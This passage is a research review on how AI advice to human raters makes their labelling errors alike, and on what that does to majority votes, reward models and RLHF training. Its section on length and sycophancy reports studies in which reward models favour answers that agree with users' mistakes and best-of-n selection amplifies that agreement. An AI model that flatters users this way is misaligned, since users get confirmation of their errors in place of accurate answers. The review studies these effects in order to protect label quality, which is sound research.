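Without suggestions, the majority chose 40 percent of the themes that GPT-4 proposed, compared with 81 to 87 percent with suggestions, depending on their form.

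| Annotators who chose the theme | GPT-4's proposals accepted, no suggestions shown | GPT-4's proposals accepted, suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Raters were most often unanimous when the tool highlighted the proposed themes in advance. Suggestions from Meta's open model Llama 3.1 had a weaker effect, and the majority accepted 65 percent of them.

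Annotators found the suggested tags about equally helpful whether or not they knew the tags came from AI. The suggestions did not save time. Annotators spent 66 to 79 seconds on each excerpt with GPT-4's suggestions and 54 seconds without them, though they may have spent some of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. Those who saw suggestions also felt more confident. They failed simple check questions no more often than the control group, so they had not just stopped reading.

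Researchers use labels like these to grade AI models, and in this study the models scored higher against labels that their own suggestions had influenced. A common grade is the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it finds, and has a maximum of 1. GPT-4's answers scored 0.47 against the control group's majority labels, but the same answers scored 0.79 against the majority labels of annotators who had seen them as a plain list. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the annotators had seen Llama's suggestions.

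The two groups also differed on which motives were common in the conversations. The control group identified "basing decisions on data" as a motive in 4 of the 200 excerpts, making it the rarest of the personal motives. Raters who saw GPT-4's list identified it in 19, which tied it for second place.

These results show that the annotators moved towards the AI, but not whether this made their answers less accurate, because the questions had no answer key. The control group's majority reflected the opinions of only five crowd workers, and such workers had shown low or medium agreement in a preliminary test. Someone checking 20 themes can easily overlook one, and a suggestion may help them notice it. *WhoSaidIt* describes a case in which annotators missed that "This doesn't look vegetarian!" belonged under the label "vegetarian", while the AI spotted it.

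Some of an AI's apparent mistakes turn out to be the annotators' own when experts check the answers. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) sampled four datasets whose labels record whether one text is factually consistent with another. Two experts re-examined every sampled item on which AI models disagreed with the original label, without seeing either answer. The researchers concluded that 6 to 21 percent of the original labels were wrong, depending on the dataset. They accepted every label that the AI agreed with, so they could not have found mistakes that people and AI shared.

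GPT-4's rise from 0.47 to 0.79 may therefore partly reflect better labels and partly reflect copying. Either way, the annotators' answers came to depend on one source. Testing whether this made the answers less accurate requires a task with known answers.

### Advice that made errors less alike

*Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 336 master's students learning to diagnose lung cancer at a teaching hospital in China. None had experience of reading scans. After a lecture, they attended a 25-minute workshop in which an instructor went through ten cases. They then judged alone whether the growths on 30 chest scans were malignant. The researchers knew the correct answers from surgery or three years of follow-up.

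The AI outlined each growth, listed its measurements and estimated the probability of cancer. It was right on 25 of the 30 scans. One group of 84 students saw the AI's output in the workshop, another saw it while judging the 30 scans (the "practice"), a third saw it both times, and a fourth never saw it.

To see how well the students' judgments would combine, He and colleagues simulated committees of three. Two students judge a scan, and if they disagree, a third decides, which amounts to a majority vote. The researchers then calculated how often each committee would be right if its members had the same individual accuracy but independent errors. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the members' error rates, this benchmark is

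1 − (q₁q₂ + q₁q₃ + q₂q₃ − 2q₁q₂q₃)

The "dependence penalty" is the benchmark minus the committee's actual accuracy. A penalty of zero means the committee did as well as it would have with independent errors.

| When students had AI | One student | Committee of three | Benchmark | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 68% | 70% | 76% | 0.06 |
| Training only | 71% | 73% | 80% | 0.07 |
| Practice only | 75% | 83% | 85% | 0.02 |
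| Training and practice | 81% | 89% | 91% | 0.02 |

Without AI, a committee was only 2 percentage points better than a single student, although independent errors would have made it 8 points better. With AI during practice, it was 8 points better out of a possible 10, so sharing an advisor made pooling more useful. Committees whose members had AI only during practice were no more accurate than the AI alone, which was right 83 percent of the time, but committees whose members had it throughout did better than the AI.

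This is partly because the students were willing to disagree with the AI. Those who had the AI only during practice were right on 77 percent of the scans it got right and 67 percent of the scans it got wrong. Because most of them were right even when the AI was wrong, a large pool of such students would tend to overrule its mistakes. The formula for voters linked by a leader gives a covariance of about 0.0014 here, a tenth of the value in the follow-the-advisor model.

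That explains why the AI did no harm, but not why errors became less alike than in the group without AI. The novices probably already shared a tendency to diagnose cancer on benign scans. Without AI, their committees did so on 42 percent of benign scans. With AI during practice, they did so on 13 percent, while the share of cancers they missed rose only from 18 to 22 percent. If raters already tend to make the same error, an advisor that does not make it can reduce the correlation between their errors.

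Another explanation, from He and colleagues, is that working with the AI helped students refine their private rules for reading scans, so that their remaining errors varied. The experiment tested neither explanation.

Students who had AI only in training may have learned similar rules from the workshop and then had nothing to correct them on new scans. But the difference between a penalty of 0.06 and one of 0.07 is too small to support a firm conclusion. It is statistically significant according to He and colleagues, but their test treats 5,000 rounds of simulation as data, even though every round reuses the same 84 students in each group and the same 30 scans.

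### Asking a chatbot for help

The hospital's AI gave a probability for every scan, whereas chatbot users can choose what to ask and get a finished answer. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) studied chatbot use in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, in which 991 people answered six forecasting questions, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe across the Mediterranean in December 2023.

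Some participants could consult GPT-4 instructed to reason like an exceptionally good forecaster. Others could consult the same model instructed to be overconfident and to neglect how often similar events had happened. A control group had an older, weaker model that gave no forecasts.

Compared with the control group, people's errors were 24 percent smaller with the well-instructed assistant and 28 percent smaller with the badly instructed one. Excluding a single question about Bitcoin reversed the order, with reductions of 41 percent for the well-instructed assistant and 29 percent for the badly instructed one.

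When the researchers asked the badly instructed assistant for its own forecasts, all six were too high, and its figure for migrants was nearly six times the true number. People who copied it would have shared a large bias. But its users did about as well as the control group on that question, so they seem to have resisted the worst advice. Users of the good assistant had errors about half as large.

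Schoenegger and colleagues predicted that the assistants would make individual forecasts more alike and so make the pooled forecasts worse. Their data did not consistently support this. The result is only mildly reassuring, because each group produced only one pooled forecast for each of six questions. The control group also had an AI, so the experiment did not compare AI with no AI. And since people could enter any number, some of the improvement in individual forecasts may have come from avoiding wild guesses, which raters choosing between two answers cannot make.

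A chatbot can also change whether people answer at all. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an Italian cartoon. They picked details that people rarely write about online, so the AI, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always made up a wrong answer. Participants could say that they did not know.

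In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 6 percent. In a repeat, the figures were 44 and 3 percent. In the later experiments, when no money was at stake, people without AI answered 27.5 percent of the questions correctly and people with AI 9.2 percent. Only one experiment measured confidence, which averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

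In the third study, which had 843 participants, people without AI or money at stake got 28 percent of the questions right, declined to answer 32 percent, and so got 40 percent wrong. With AI, people got 11 percent right, declined to answer 2 percent, and got 87 percent wrong.

This matters for a rater pool because an "I don't know" response keeps a guess out of the combined label and shows the developer that the item is hard. If AI advice leads raters to answer instead, the developer receives more labels and has less reason to doubt them, even though many of the additional labels may come from the same source.

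Paying for accuracy helped a little. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with a reminder on every question. They asked the AI about 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 without the incentive, and got 16 percent right instead of 11. They declined to answer 8 percent of the questions, compared with 41 percent among people who had the same incentive but no AI. The results were similar when the advice appeared automatically instead of on request.

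Marcoccia and colleagues argue that relying on such poor advice cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But the participants presumably did not know that the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that were hard for the AI, and someone whose chatbot is usually right may reasonably trust it. Newer models often answered all but one of the questions correctly. The experiments show what can happen on items that an AI gets wrong, not on a typical item. They don't show whether people would also stop saying "I don't know" if the advice were usually right.

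### Influence that outlasts the advice

AI advice can still affect raters after they stop receiving it. In a second experiment, He and colleagues gave 80 new students the AI for the first 15 scans but not the last 15. On the last 15, these students were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for students who had never had AI. Their dependence penalty was also lower, at 0.03 instead of 0.05. They apparently learned from the AI without all learning the same mistakes.

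Vicente and Matute found in an earlier study that people kept making a biased AI's errors after its help ended, even though they could do the task well without help. In the experiments reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), they had people diagnose an imaginary disease from pictures of tissue by judging which of two cell colours was more common. Participants judged 60 pictures with help from an AI whose errors all went in the same direction, and then 25 pictures alone. Warning people that AI can be wrong or biased reduced this effect, but those who received the warning and the AI's help still made more errors than people who had never had help.

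If a whole pool of raters had learned from the same biased AI, they could share that bias even in a session where nobody used AI, and software that checks for copying and pasting would not detect it.

Spiro looked for this kind of influence outside the laboratory, on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. Spiro took 179 yes-or-no questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in late November 2022, and compared each question's last combined forecast before November with its first one after the end of January.

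The forecasts had moved slightly in the direction of what AI models predicted, with a correlation of 0.20. But people and AI may both move towards the truth as evidence accumulates. Spiro separated the two influences with a regression:

change in forecast = constant + b₁ × (outcome − earlier forecast) + b₂ × (AI forecast − earlier forecast)

In this equation, b₁ measures how far the crowd moved towards the actual outcome, recorded as 0 or 1, and b₂ measures any further movement towards the AI's forecast. Spiro estimated b₂ at 0.023, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, so the test found no AI influence beyond ordinary updating towards the truth.

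The test could easily have missed an effect. The margin of error includes the possibility that the crowd moved 7 percent of the way to the AI's forecast, and Spiro calculates that the test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The AI forecasts also came from models that Spiro consulted in 2025, none of which existed in early 2023. ChatGPT had been available for only about two months when the later forecasts began.

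Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to defer to AI. Their combined forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.084, about half that of the best model (0.161). Spiro found no drop in the variance of the combined forecasts across questions after ChatGPT's release, but this variance doesn't measure how much forecasters disagreed with each other on the same question.

### What separates the harmful cases from the helpful ones

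The key quantity in the formula for voters linked by a leader is how much more accurate raters are when the AI is right than when it is wrong. We can use an experiment in which people judged AI outputs to see how the display of advice affects that difference.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes work at Google DeepMind in which Prolific raters judged whether sentences by the company's Gemini models were accurate. A fact-checking AI searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence level. Different groups of raters saw different parts of this output. The main comparison covered 280 sentences on which the AI had low confidence and was right about 60 percent of the time.

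| Raters | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues: no AI help | 71% | 62% | 10 |
| Jain and colleagues: search results and quotations | 79% | 64% | 15 |
| Jain and colleagues: quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | below 62% | more than 24 |
| He and colleagues: AI in practice only | 77% | 67% | 10 |
| He and colleagues: AI in training and practice | 84% | 65% | 19 |
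| Follow-the-advisor model | 82% | 42% | 40 |

Raters without help also did worse on the sentences that the AI got wrong, so part of each difference comes from items that are hard for both people and AI. Quotations helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when it was right but made raters significantly less accurate when it was wrong. Schroeder and colleagues likewise found the most unanimity when the tool highlighted the AI's choices in advance.

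The advisor's accuracy also matters, especially on items where raters tend to make the same mistakes. The hospital's AI was right on five scans out of six and corrected the students' tendency to mistake benign growths for cancer. The AI in the film experiments was nearly always wrong, and the raters had no shared errors for it to correct. The same degree of trust would have made raters more accurate with the hospital's AI and less accurate with the film AI.

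Whether raters work through the item themselves probably also matters. The students had to examine a scan and interpret a probability, whereas participants in the film experiments could copy a finished answer. He and colleagues think this mental effort was necessary for the AI to help, but they did not vary it. Their study also differs from the film experiments in the task, the participants and the AI's accuracy, so comparing the two cannot show how much the effort contributed.

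Jain and colleagues did not have enough ratings per sentence to compare pooled labels across all the displays, but they collected more for the display with search results and quotations. With that display, on sentences where the AI had low confidence, individual raters were right 75 percent of the time and the majority was right 85 percent of the time. A majority vote of five independent raters with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 90 percent of the time, so the raters still shared some errors, but pooling remained worthwhile.

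The best display may also change as raters improve. In a later round, when the raters had more practice, their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences was 83 percent, up from 75 percent. On the sentences where the AI had low confidence, the quotations no longer helped them. Showing them the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than giving them no help.

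## What a model learns from labels whose errors are correlated

The Bradley-Terry formula, which reward models use to predict raters' choices, is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the scores, or rewards, of the two answers. If the rewards are equal, the chance that a rater prefers A is 50 percent. A gap of 1 in A's favour makes it 73 percent, and a gap of 2 makes it 88 percent.

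Training works backwards from the labels. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, developers fit the reward model by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting it until the formula makes the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If many raters judge one pair and the model fits that pair exactly, the result is

r_A − r_B = ln(share preferring A / share preferring B)

Suppose 60 percent of unaided raters prefer A to B. The reward gap is ln(60/40) = 0.41. Suppose next that 40 percent of the raters follow an AI advisor and the rest judge for themselves. If the advisor favours A, A's share rises to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 76 percent and the gap rises to 1.15. If the advisor favours B, A's share falls to 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 percent and the gap becomes −0.58. The reward model then scores B higher, although most raters would have chosen A on their own.

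Developers then train the language model to write answers with high rewards, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives the effect for an ideally trained model. If the labels change the reward gap by Δ, the odds that the model writes A rather than B change by a factor of e^(Δ/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. At λ = 0.5, advice in favour of A multiplies those odds by about 4.5, and advice in favour of B divides them by about 7.

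### Why one rater per item is not a safeguard

In the follow-the-advisor model, shared advice improved the majority vote of 5 raters and did harm only in large pools, such as one of 101. A developer who collects one label per pair might therefore expect shared advice to do no harm. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes this practice as assuming that one annotator's label is a random draw from the preferences of the whole population. If so, one label per pair is enough, because the reward model averages out the random errors over many similar pairs.

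The same averaging preserves any error that recurs across those pairs. Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs, each with a long and a short answer of equal quality. Unaided raters would split evenly, but the advisor picks the long answer in 70 percent of pairs. Only one rater labels each pair, and follows the advisor with probability 0.4. The long answer then wins 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 58 percent of the time. Chance would typically move this figure by only half a percentage point, so the pattern is clear in the labels, and the reward model learns to score long answers about 0.32 higher.

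Collecting more labels per pair can make this worse. If five raters judge each pair and the developer trains on their majority vote, the long answer wins 63 percent of the time, because the majority vote matches the advisor's choice more often than a single rater does.

An advisor's errors do less harm if they are unrelated to length, tone or anything else in the answers, because the reward model can then average them out like random errors.

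Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk put this in general terms. If a fraction f of the labels come from raters whose chance of preferring A has shifted by δ, the average shifts by f × δ, however many labels there are and even if the raters are independent. They hypothesize that stress from reading distressing material causes such a shift, and their numbers are only illustrative, but the arithmetic applies equally to a shift caused by an advisor.

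Developers usually test a reward model on labels they held back from training. If the same advised raters produced those labels, the model scores higher for having learned the advisor's leaning. Schroeder and colleagues found a similar effect in their experiment, where GPT-4 scored higher against labels that its own suggestions had influenced.

### Random mistakes and shared leanings in experiments

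Reward models tolerate a lot of random error. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) flipped 33.6 percent of 300,000 labels to simulate noise, and the results followed the same scaling trend as with clean labels, though slightly less closely.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of human-labelled pairs. Swapping about 16 percent of pairs halved the average reward gap for a small reward model, and swapping about 33 percent halved it for a larger one. The Bradley-Terry formula implies a similar drop. If raters split 90 to 10 on a pair, randomly swapping a sixth of the labels changes the split to about 77 to 23, which cuts the gap from 2.2 to 1.2 but leaves the better answer ahead.

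The damage was much greater when Wu swapped the labels on the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest reward gaps. The small model's preference then flipped on 40 percent of pairs, compared with 23 percent when the swaps were on the pairs with the largest gaps. All the close pairs had the wrong label, so there were no correct labels on similar pairs to offset the errors. Raters probably rely on an advisor most when two answers seem about equally good, which would concentrate its influence on these pairs.

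Standard checks may not reveal the problem. Random swaps in 10 percent of pairs lowered the reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points.

Some systematic errors do little harm. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a consistent shift in how raters used a graded scale barely affected the reward model, while random labels gradually made it worse. Shifting the scale probably matters little because it mostly leaves the order of the answers unchanged, whereas a bias towards one kind of answer changes that order.

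Length is the best-known example of such a leaning. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that reward models have favoured long answers since developers first applied RLHF to language models. The paper cites an estimate that an AI annotator following a principle of preferring longer answers reproduced 57 percent of the human choices on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare AI models. Some of those long answers were presumably better, so the figure does not measure bias alone.

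AI-written labels can favour behaviour that their instructions discourage. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's Gemma model labelled answers according to written principles that discourage sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong. The reward model fitted to those labels still rewarded sycophancy.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tested how this leaning affects a model's replies. They took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. They then had a language model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies made agreement with the error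 more common on the questions where agreeing replies had scored higher, and less common on the rest.

These experiments support each step by which a shared bias in the labels changes the model's behaviour. None of them gave human raters a common AI advisor, so it is unknown how strongly such an advisor would bias a real reward model.

### What a human label adds

A developer can also have the AI label every pair, so paying for human labels makes sense only if they contain information about the right answer that the AI's labels lack.

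Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, define the marginal value of AI advice as what it adds to a person's own knowledge when someone makes the best possible use of both. The same definition works in the other direction:

added information = information in the AI's verdict and the human label together − information in the AI's verdict alone

The unit can be the bit, which is the information needed to decide between two equally likely answers. The table applies the definition to the follow-the-advisor model, in which the AI is right 90 percent of the time and unaided raters 70 percent.

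| How often the rater follows the AI | Label's accuracy | Information in the label alone | Added to the AI's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 70% | 0.12 bits | 0.044 bits |
| 40% of the time | 78% | 0.24 bits | 0.020 bits |
| Always | 90% | 0.53 bits | 0 |

When a rater follows the AI 40 percent of the time, each label contains twice as much information on its own but adds less than half as much to what the AI's answer already provides. A rater who always follows the AI adds nothing the developer couldn't get by asking the AI directly.

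When there are two options, a human label adds no information beyond the AI's verdict if it matches that verdict equally often whether the verdict is right or wrong. In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, unaided raters matched the AI's right verdicts 33 percentage points more often than its wrong ones. For raters who saw the AI's search results and quotations, the difference was 43 points. AI help can therefore increase what raters add if it gives them evidence to judge instead of a verdict to copy.

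Jain and colleagues also used this information to improve the labels. The AI alone was right on 87.7 percent of all sentences. Where its confidence was low, they replaced its verdict with the raters' majority vote. This raised accuracy to 89.3 percent with unaided raters and to 91.3 percent with raters who had seen the search results and quotations.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, had less success. It collected judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 items, many of them about detecting deception or unsafe actions by AI. Groups of three unaided raters were right on 62.5 percent of the items, and the AI model Sonnet on 65.3 percent. The raters were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7 percent, so someone who always knew which to trust would have been right on 78 percent. People also had more to add than a second AI would have, because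 their errors had a correlation of 0.41 with the models' errors, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet's errors and those of Google's Gemini.

AI help removed much of this advantage. One group of raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short rationale. On the items Sonnet got wrong, their accuracy was 20.6 percent, compared with 36.7 percent for unaided raters, so the share of all items on which people could correct Sonnet fell from 12.7 to about 7 percent. In a different method, Gemini split each task into parts and filled in most of them. Accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong was then 21.8 percent instead of 36.2 percent.

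The raters did better on the items the AI got right, so overall accuracy hardly changed (61.7 and 64.5 percent) and did not reveal the loss. Shi and colleagues caution that the comparison is observational. On two of the eight datasets, the assistants could not search the web but the comparison models could, which may explain some of the assisted raters' mistakes.

Developers also need to know when to trust the raters over the AI. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of rater. Even with the best rule for each, the combined answers were on average 0.3 points less accurate than those of the raters or the AI alone, whichever was better. The AI's confidence was a good guide in the fact-checking experiment but a poor one in Shi and colleagues' tests.

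### When raters cannot do the task alone

Independence among raters is worth protecting only if they are right more often than chance. If each rater is right 50 percent of the time on a two-option task, a majority of 1,001 independent raters is also right 50 percent of the time, and the expected reward gap is zero.

If these raters see advice from an AI that is right 70 percent of the time, and follow it 40 percent of the time, each label has a 58 percent chance of being right, and on average the reward gap favours the right answer. The majority of a very large pool repeats the AI's answer and is right 70 percent of the time. Although the raters share nearly all their systematic errors, their labels are far better than independent ones. The case for advice is even stronger on trick questions, where a large independent pool would almost always choose the wrong answer.

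AI is more accurate than lay raters on many tasks. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared groups of online raters with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. On graduate-level science questions, the raters were right 44 percent of the time and the AI 68 percent. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the raters were right 12.5 percent of the time and the AI 19 percent. The strongest models now answer most of that exam correctly, so the gap between lay raters and AI has widened.

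Xu and colleagues also tested assistance on 122 items where GPT-5-mini had been least confident. Unaided raters were right 28.4 percent of the time, compared with 38.3 percent for raters who saw the AI's two most likely answers with explanations. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on the items the AI got right and by 5.3 points on the items it got wrong, though the smaller rise could be chance. There was no sign that the advice made raters lose correct answers, but people who can rarely solve a task alone have few to lose.

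Some developers already let annotators use AI. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) allowed their annotators to consult search engines and leading AI models, forbade them to rely fully on AI, and counted the results as human annotation. Their best reward model outperformed every other open one on seven benchmarks. This doesn't show how much the annotators' use of AI contributed, because the result reflects the whole pipeline, including millions of pairs that AI models selected without human help.

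The argument for assistance shows that AI advice is better than guessing, but not that passing the advice through raters improves it. In the example with guessing raters, the AI alone is right 70 percent of the time, while the advised labels are right 58 percent of the time. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the AI alone was right on 37.7 percent of the items, and the assisted raters did better by less than one item in 122. If raters add no information, the developer should label the pairs with the AI and record that an AI labeled them.

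Raters who can't solve a task may still be able to check a solution. Someone who would never have found a bug in a long program may be able to confirm it once an AI points to the line. Shi and colleagues suggest having AI produce evidence, tests or small subtasks that people can verify. Raters would then add information that was missing from the AI's verdict and that they could not have supplied alone.

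### From one model generation to the next

Developers use the labels to train a new model, and raters may then turn to that model for advice. Two lines of arithmetic, with invented numbers, illustrate what could happen to an advisor's bias:

advisor's next bias = f × advisor's bias + (1 − f) × raters' own bias

raters' next bias = raters' own bias + d × (advisor's bias − raters' own bias)

Here f is the weight raters give the advice while rating, and d is how far their own views drift towards the advisor's each generation. Suppose the first advisor scores long answers 10 points too high, the raters start with no bias, and f is 0.4.

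| Generation | Advisor's bias, no drift (d = 0) | Advisor's bias, some drift (d = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 10 |
| Second | 4 | 4 |
| Third | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Fourth | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Long run | 0 | 1.4 |

If raters rely on the advisor only while rating, their own unbiased judgment reduces the bias in every generation until it disappears. If their views also drift, they reintroduce part of the bias even when they ignore the advice. The share of the bias that remains in the long run is d / (d + 1 − f), here one seventh. The experiments in which people kept making a biased AI's errors after its help ended suggest that some drift is possible.

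Two omitted effects could change the result. If experience outside the rating task keeps moving raters' judgments back towards the truth, the bias eventually fades despite the drift. But if training amplifies the bias in the labels, as in the sycophancy experiments, the bias lasts longer. Even without drift, it would grow if training multiplied it by more than 1/f, which is 2.5 here.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, analysed a loop with a harsher outcome. In their mathematical model, many people and one AI estimate an unknown number. The people keep gathering evidence of their own, but everyone treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although the AI has learned from their estimates. They therefore count the same evidence again and again. The group never settles on the truth if

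number of people × AI's trust in people × people's trust in the AI > 1

where a trust of 1 means taking the other's stated certainty at face value. With 100 people, any trust above 0.1 on both sides is enough.

Qiu and colleagues also looked for such a loop in real conversations with OpenAI's GPT models. The variety of concepts in users' messages dropped and stayed lower after the release of some new versions, though in other cases it rose. This is weak evidence of a loop, because a new version can also change who uses a chatbot and what for, and a narrower range of topics does not mean people's beliefs have become less accurate.

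## Moral questions, where there is no answer key

Most experiments on crowds used questions with known answers, such as how many murders Switzerland registered or whether a growth on a scan was malignant. But raters also judge whether a reply is harmful or unfair, or whether it gives good moral advice. Nobody can look up the answers to such questions, so a developer can't measure the raters' errors or how strongly those errors are correlated. Lorenz and colleagues suggested that people may herd more on matters of opinion than on facts, so influence may also be stronger here.

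The definition of independence also assumes a correct answer. If a question has none, or none that anyone can check, the developer first has to decide what the label should measure. Suppose a woman asks an AI model what to tell her father, who has dementia and keeps asking where his wife is, although she died last year. The model suggests telling him that she is out shopping, and 100 raters judge whether this advice is acceptable. Working alone, 60 approve and 40 object.

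### Three things a moral label could measure

The label could measure a moral truth that raters perceive imperfectly. Then either the 40 objectors or the 60 others are mistaken, and raters' independence matters for the same reason it does on factual questions. A shared advisor can correct mistakes that raters would have made alone, but if a large pool follows it too often, the pool only repeats the advisor's verdict.

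The developer can't calculate how much deference a large pool can tolerate, however, because that depends on how often raters are right when they judge alone, and nobody knows that figure for moral questions. On some moral questions, raters may be right less than half the time. Whole societies have accepted slavery, and a large pool of independent raters from such a society would have made the same mistake.

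This view also assumes that other people's moral judgments are evidence. The philosopher Heinzelmann describes a debate about whether disagreement from an equally competent person is, by itself, evidence against your moral judgment. If it isn't, there is little reason to look for moral truth by counting votes.

Alternatively, the label could measure the spread of views in a population. Raters who sincerely report their views can't then be wrong about the item, although they can misread it or click the wrong button. The main error is the difference between the pool's views and the population's. Independence here means that the developer samples raters separately and they report views they already hold. If 60 percent of the population approves, a random sample of 1,000 raters will typically miss that figure by about 1.5 points. If 40 percent of the raters follow an AI that approves, about 76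 percent of the sample will report approval, and a larger sample won't bring that figure closer to 60.

A shared advisor can spoil this kind of label without moving the average. Suppose half the population rates the lie 2 out of 10 for acceptability and the other half rates it 8. If an AI suggests 5 and every rater moves halfway towards it, the ratings become 3.5 and 6.5. The average is still 5, but the gap between the two groups has halved. On a factual question this would not harm the pooled answer, but here the developer also wanted to know how far apart the groups were.

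A third possibility is that the label should measure the judgment people would reach after learning the relevant facts, hearing the main arguments and thinking without hurry. An error is then the gap between a rater's answer and that considered judgment. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests that the gap can matter. Raters who judged harm inconsistently also tended to be more permissive, and in small samples, leaving out the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. A judgment that changes for no apparent reason is probably not a considered one, although a consistent judgment can be thoughtless too.

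On this view, an advisor improves the label if it helps raters think, but corrupts it if they rely on the advice instead of thinking. Raters can share arguments as long as they weigh them for themselves. But nobody can observe what people would conclude on reflection, and their conclusions may depend on which arguments they hear and in what order. People may also still disagree after reflecting.

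### The same labels from a reason and from a verdict

Suppose the raters ask an AI about the dementia case. In one version, it points out that the father forgets each conversation, so whenever he hears that his wife is dead, he grieves as if for the first time. None of the raters had thought of this. Thirty-five of the objectors change their minds, and 95 of the 100 raters approve. In the other version, the AI answers "acceptable" without giving a reason, and again 95 approve, so the developer receives identical labels in both versions.

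| What the label should measure | The AI gave a reason | The AI gave only a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Moral truth | Better if the reason is sound, and the raters' approval is some evidence that it is | About as good as the AI's own verdict |
| Current spread of views | Wrong, because only 60 percent of people approve | Wrong by the same amount |
| Judgment on reflection | Probably closer | Closer only by luck |

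Showing raters the AI's reason spoils a measurement of current views as badly as showing them only its verdict. The reason leaves raters better informed, but most of the population has not heard the argument. A pollster who briefs people before questioning them has the same problem.

The two versions differ in how the raters would have responded to other advice. For a bare verdict to raise approval from 60 to 95 percent, about 88 percent of the raters must have adopted it regardless of their own opinion. If the AI had answered "unacceptable", the same raters would have produced an approval rate of about 8 percent, so we can learn very little about the lie from their labels. Raters who weigh reasons would not have followed every argument. Most of them would presumably have rejected the argument that the lie is acceptable because old people's feelings don't matter.

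They would also judge new cases differently. Someone who understood the point about repeated grief would be less tolerant of the same lie to a father with mild memory loss, because he might remember it and find out the truth, whereas someone who copied a verdict would have learned nothing that applies to his case.

Convergence can be moral learning if people change their minds because of a reason they understood and could have rejected. *Who's Afraid of Adversariality?* describes a similar idea from the theory of argument, that people who exchange reasons may come to agree because they are converging on the truth. This assumes that argument is a good way to find the truth, but bad arguments can also persuade people.

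Even good reasons leave some dependence between raters, because the AI chose the argument that each of them weighed separately. It could instead have pointed out that a neighbour might tell the father the truth, and that he might then stop trusting his daughter. That argument is also relevant, and it might have moved the pool the other way. And if the father does remember some of these conversations, every rater who relied on the AI's claim made the same factual mistake.

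### Experiments on AI moral advice

Researchers began testing whether chatbots influence moral judgments soon after ChatGPT's release. In December 2022, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against. They then showed each participant one of these answers and asked them to judge one of two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one, someone can switch it to a track where it will kill one person. In the other, someone can stop it by pushing a large stranger off a bridge into its path.

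The advice shifted judgments in both versions, and in the bridge version it reversed the majority. Telling people the advice came from a chatbot made little difference. Eighty percent said they would have judged the same way without advice, but the judgments they said they would have made also depended on the advice they had read. Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people and, as planned, analysed only the 767 who could later identify both the advisor and the advice. These were probably the more attentive readers, so the effect on everyone else may have differed.

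*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925 people, in which ChatGPT's advice had about as much influence as an expert's. ChatGPT's advice had less influence on some decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions.

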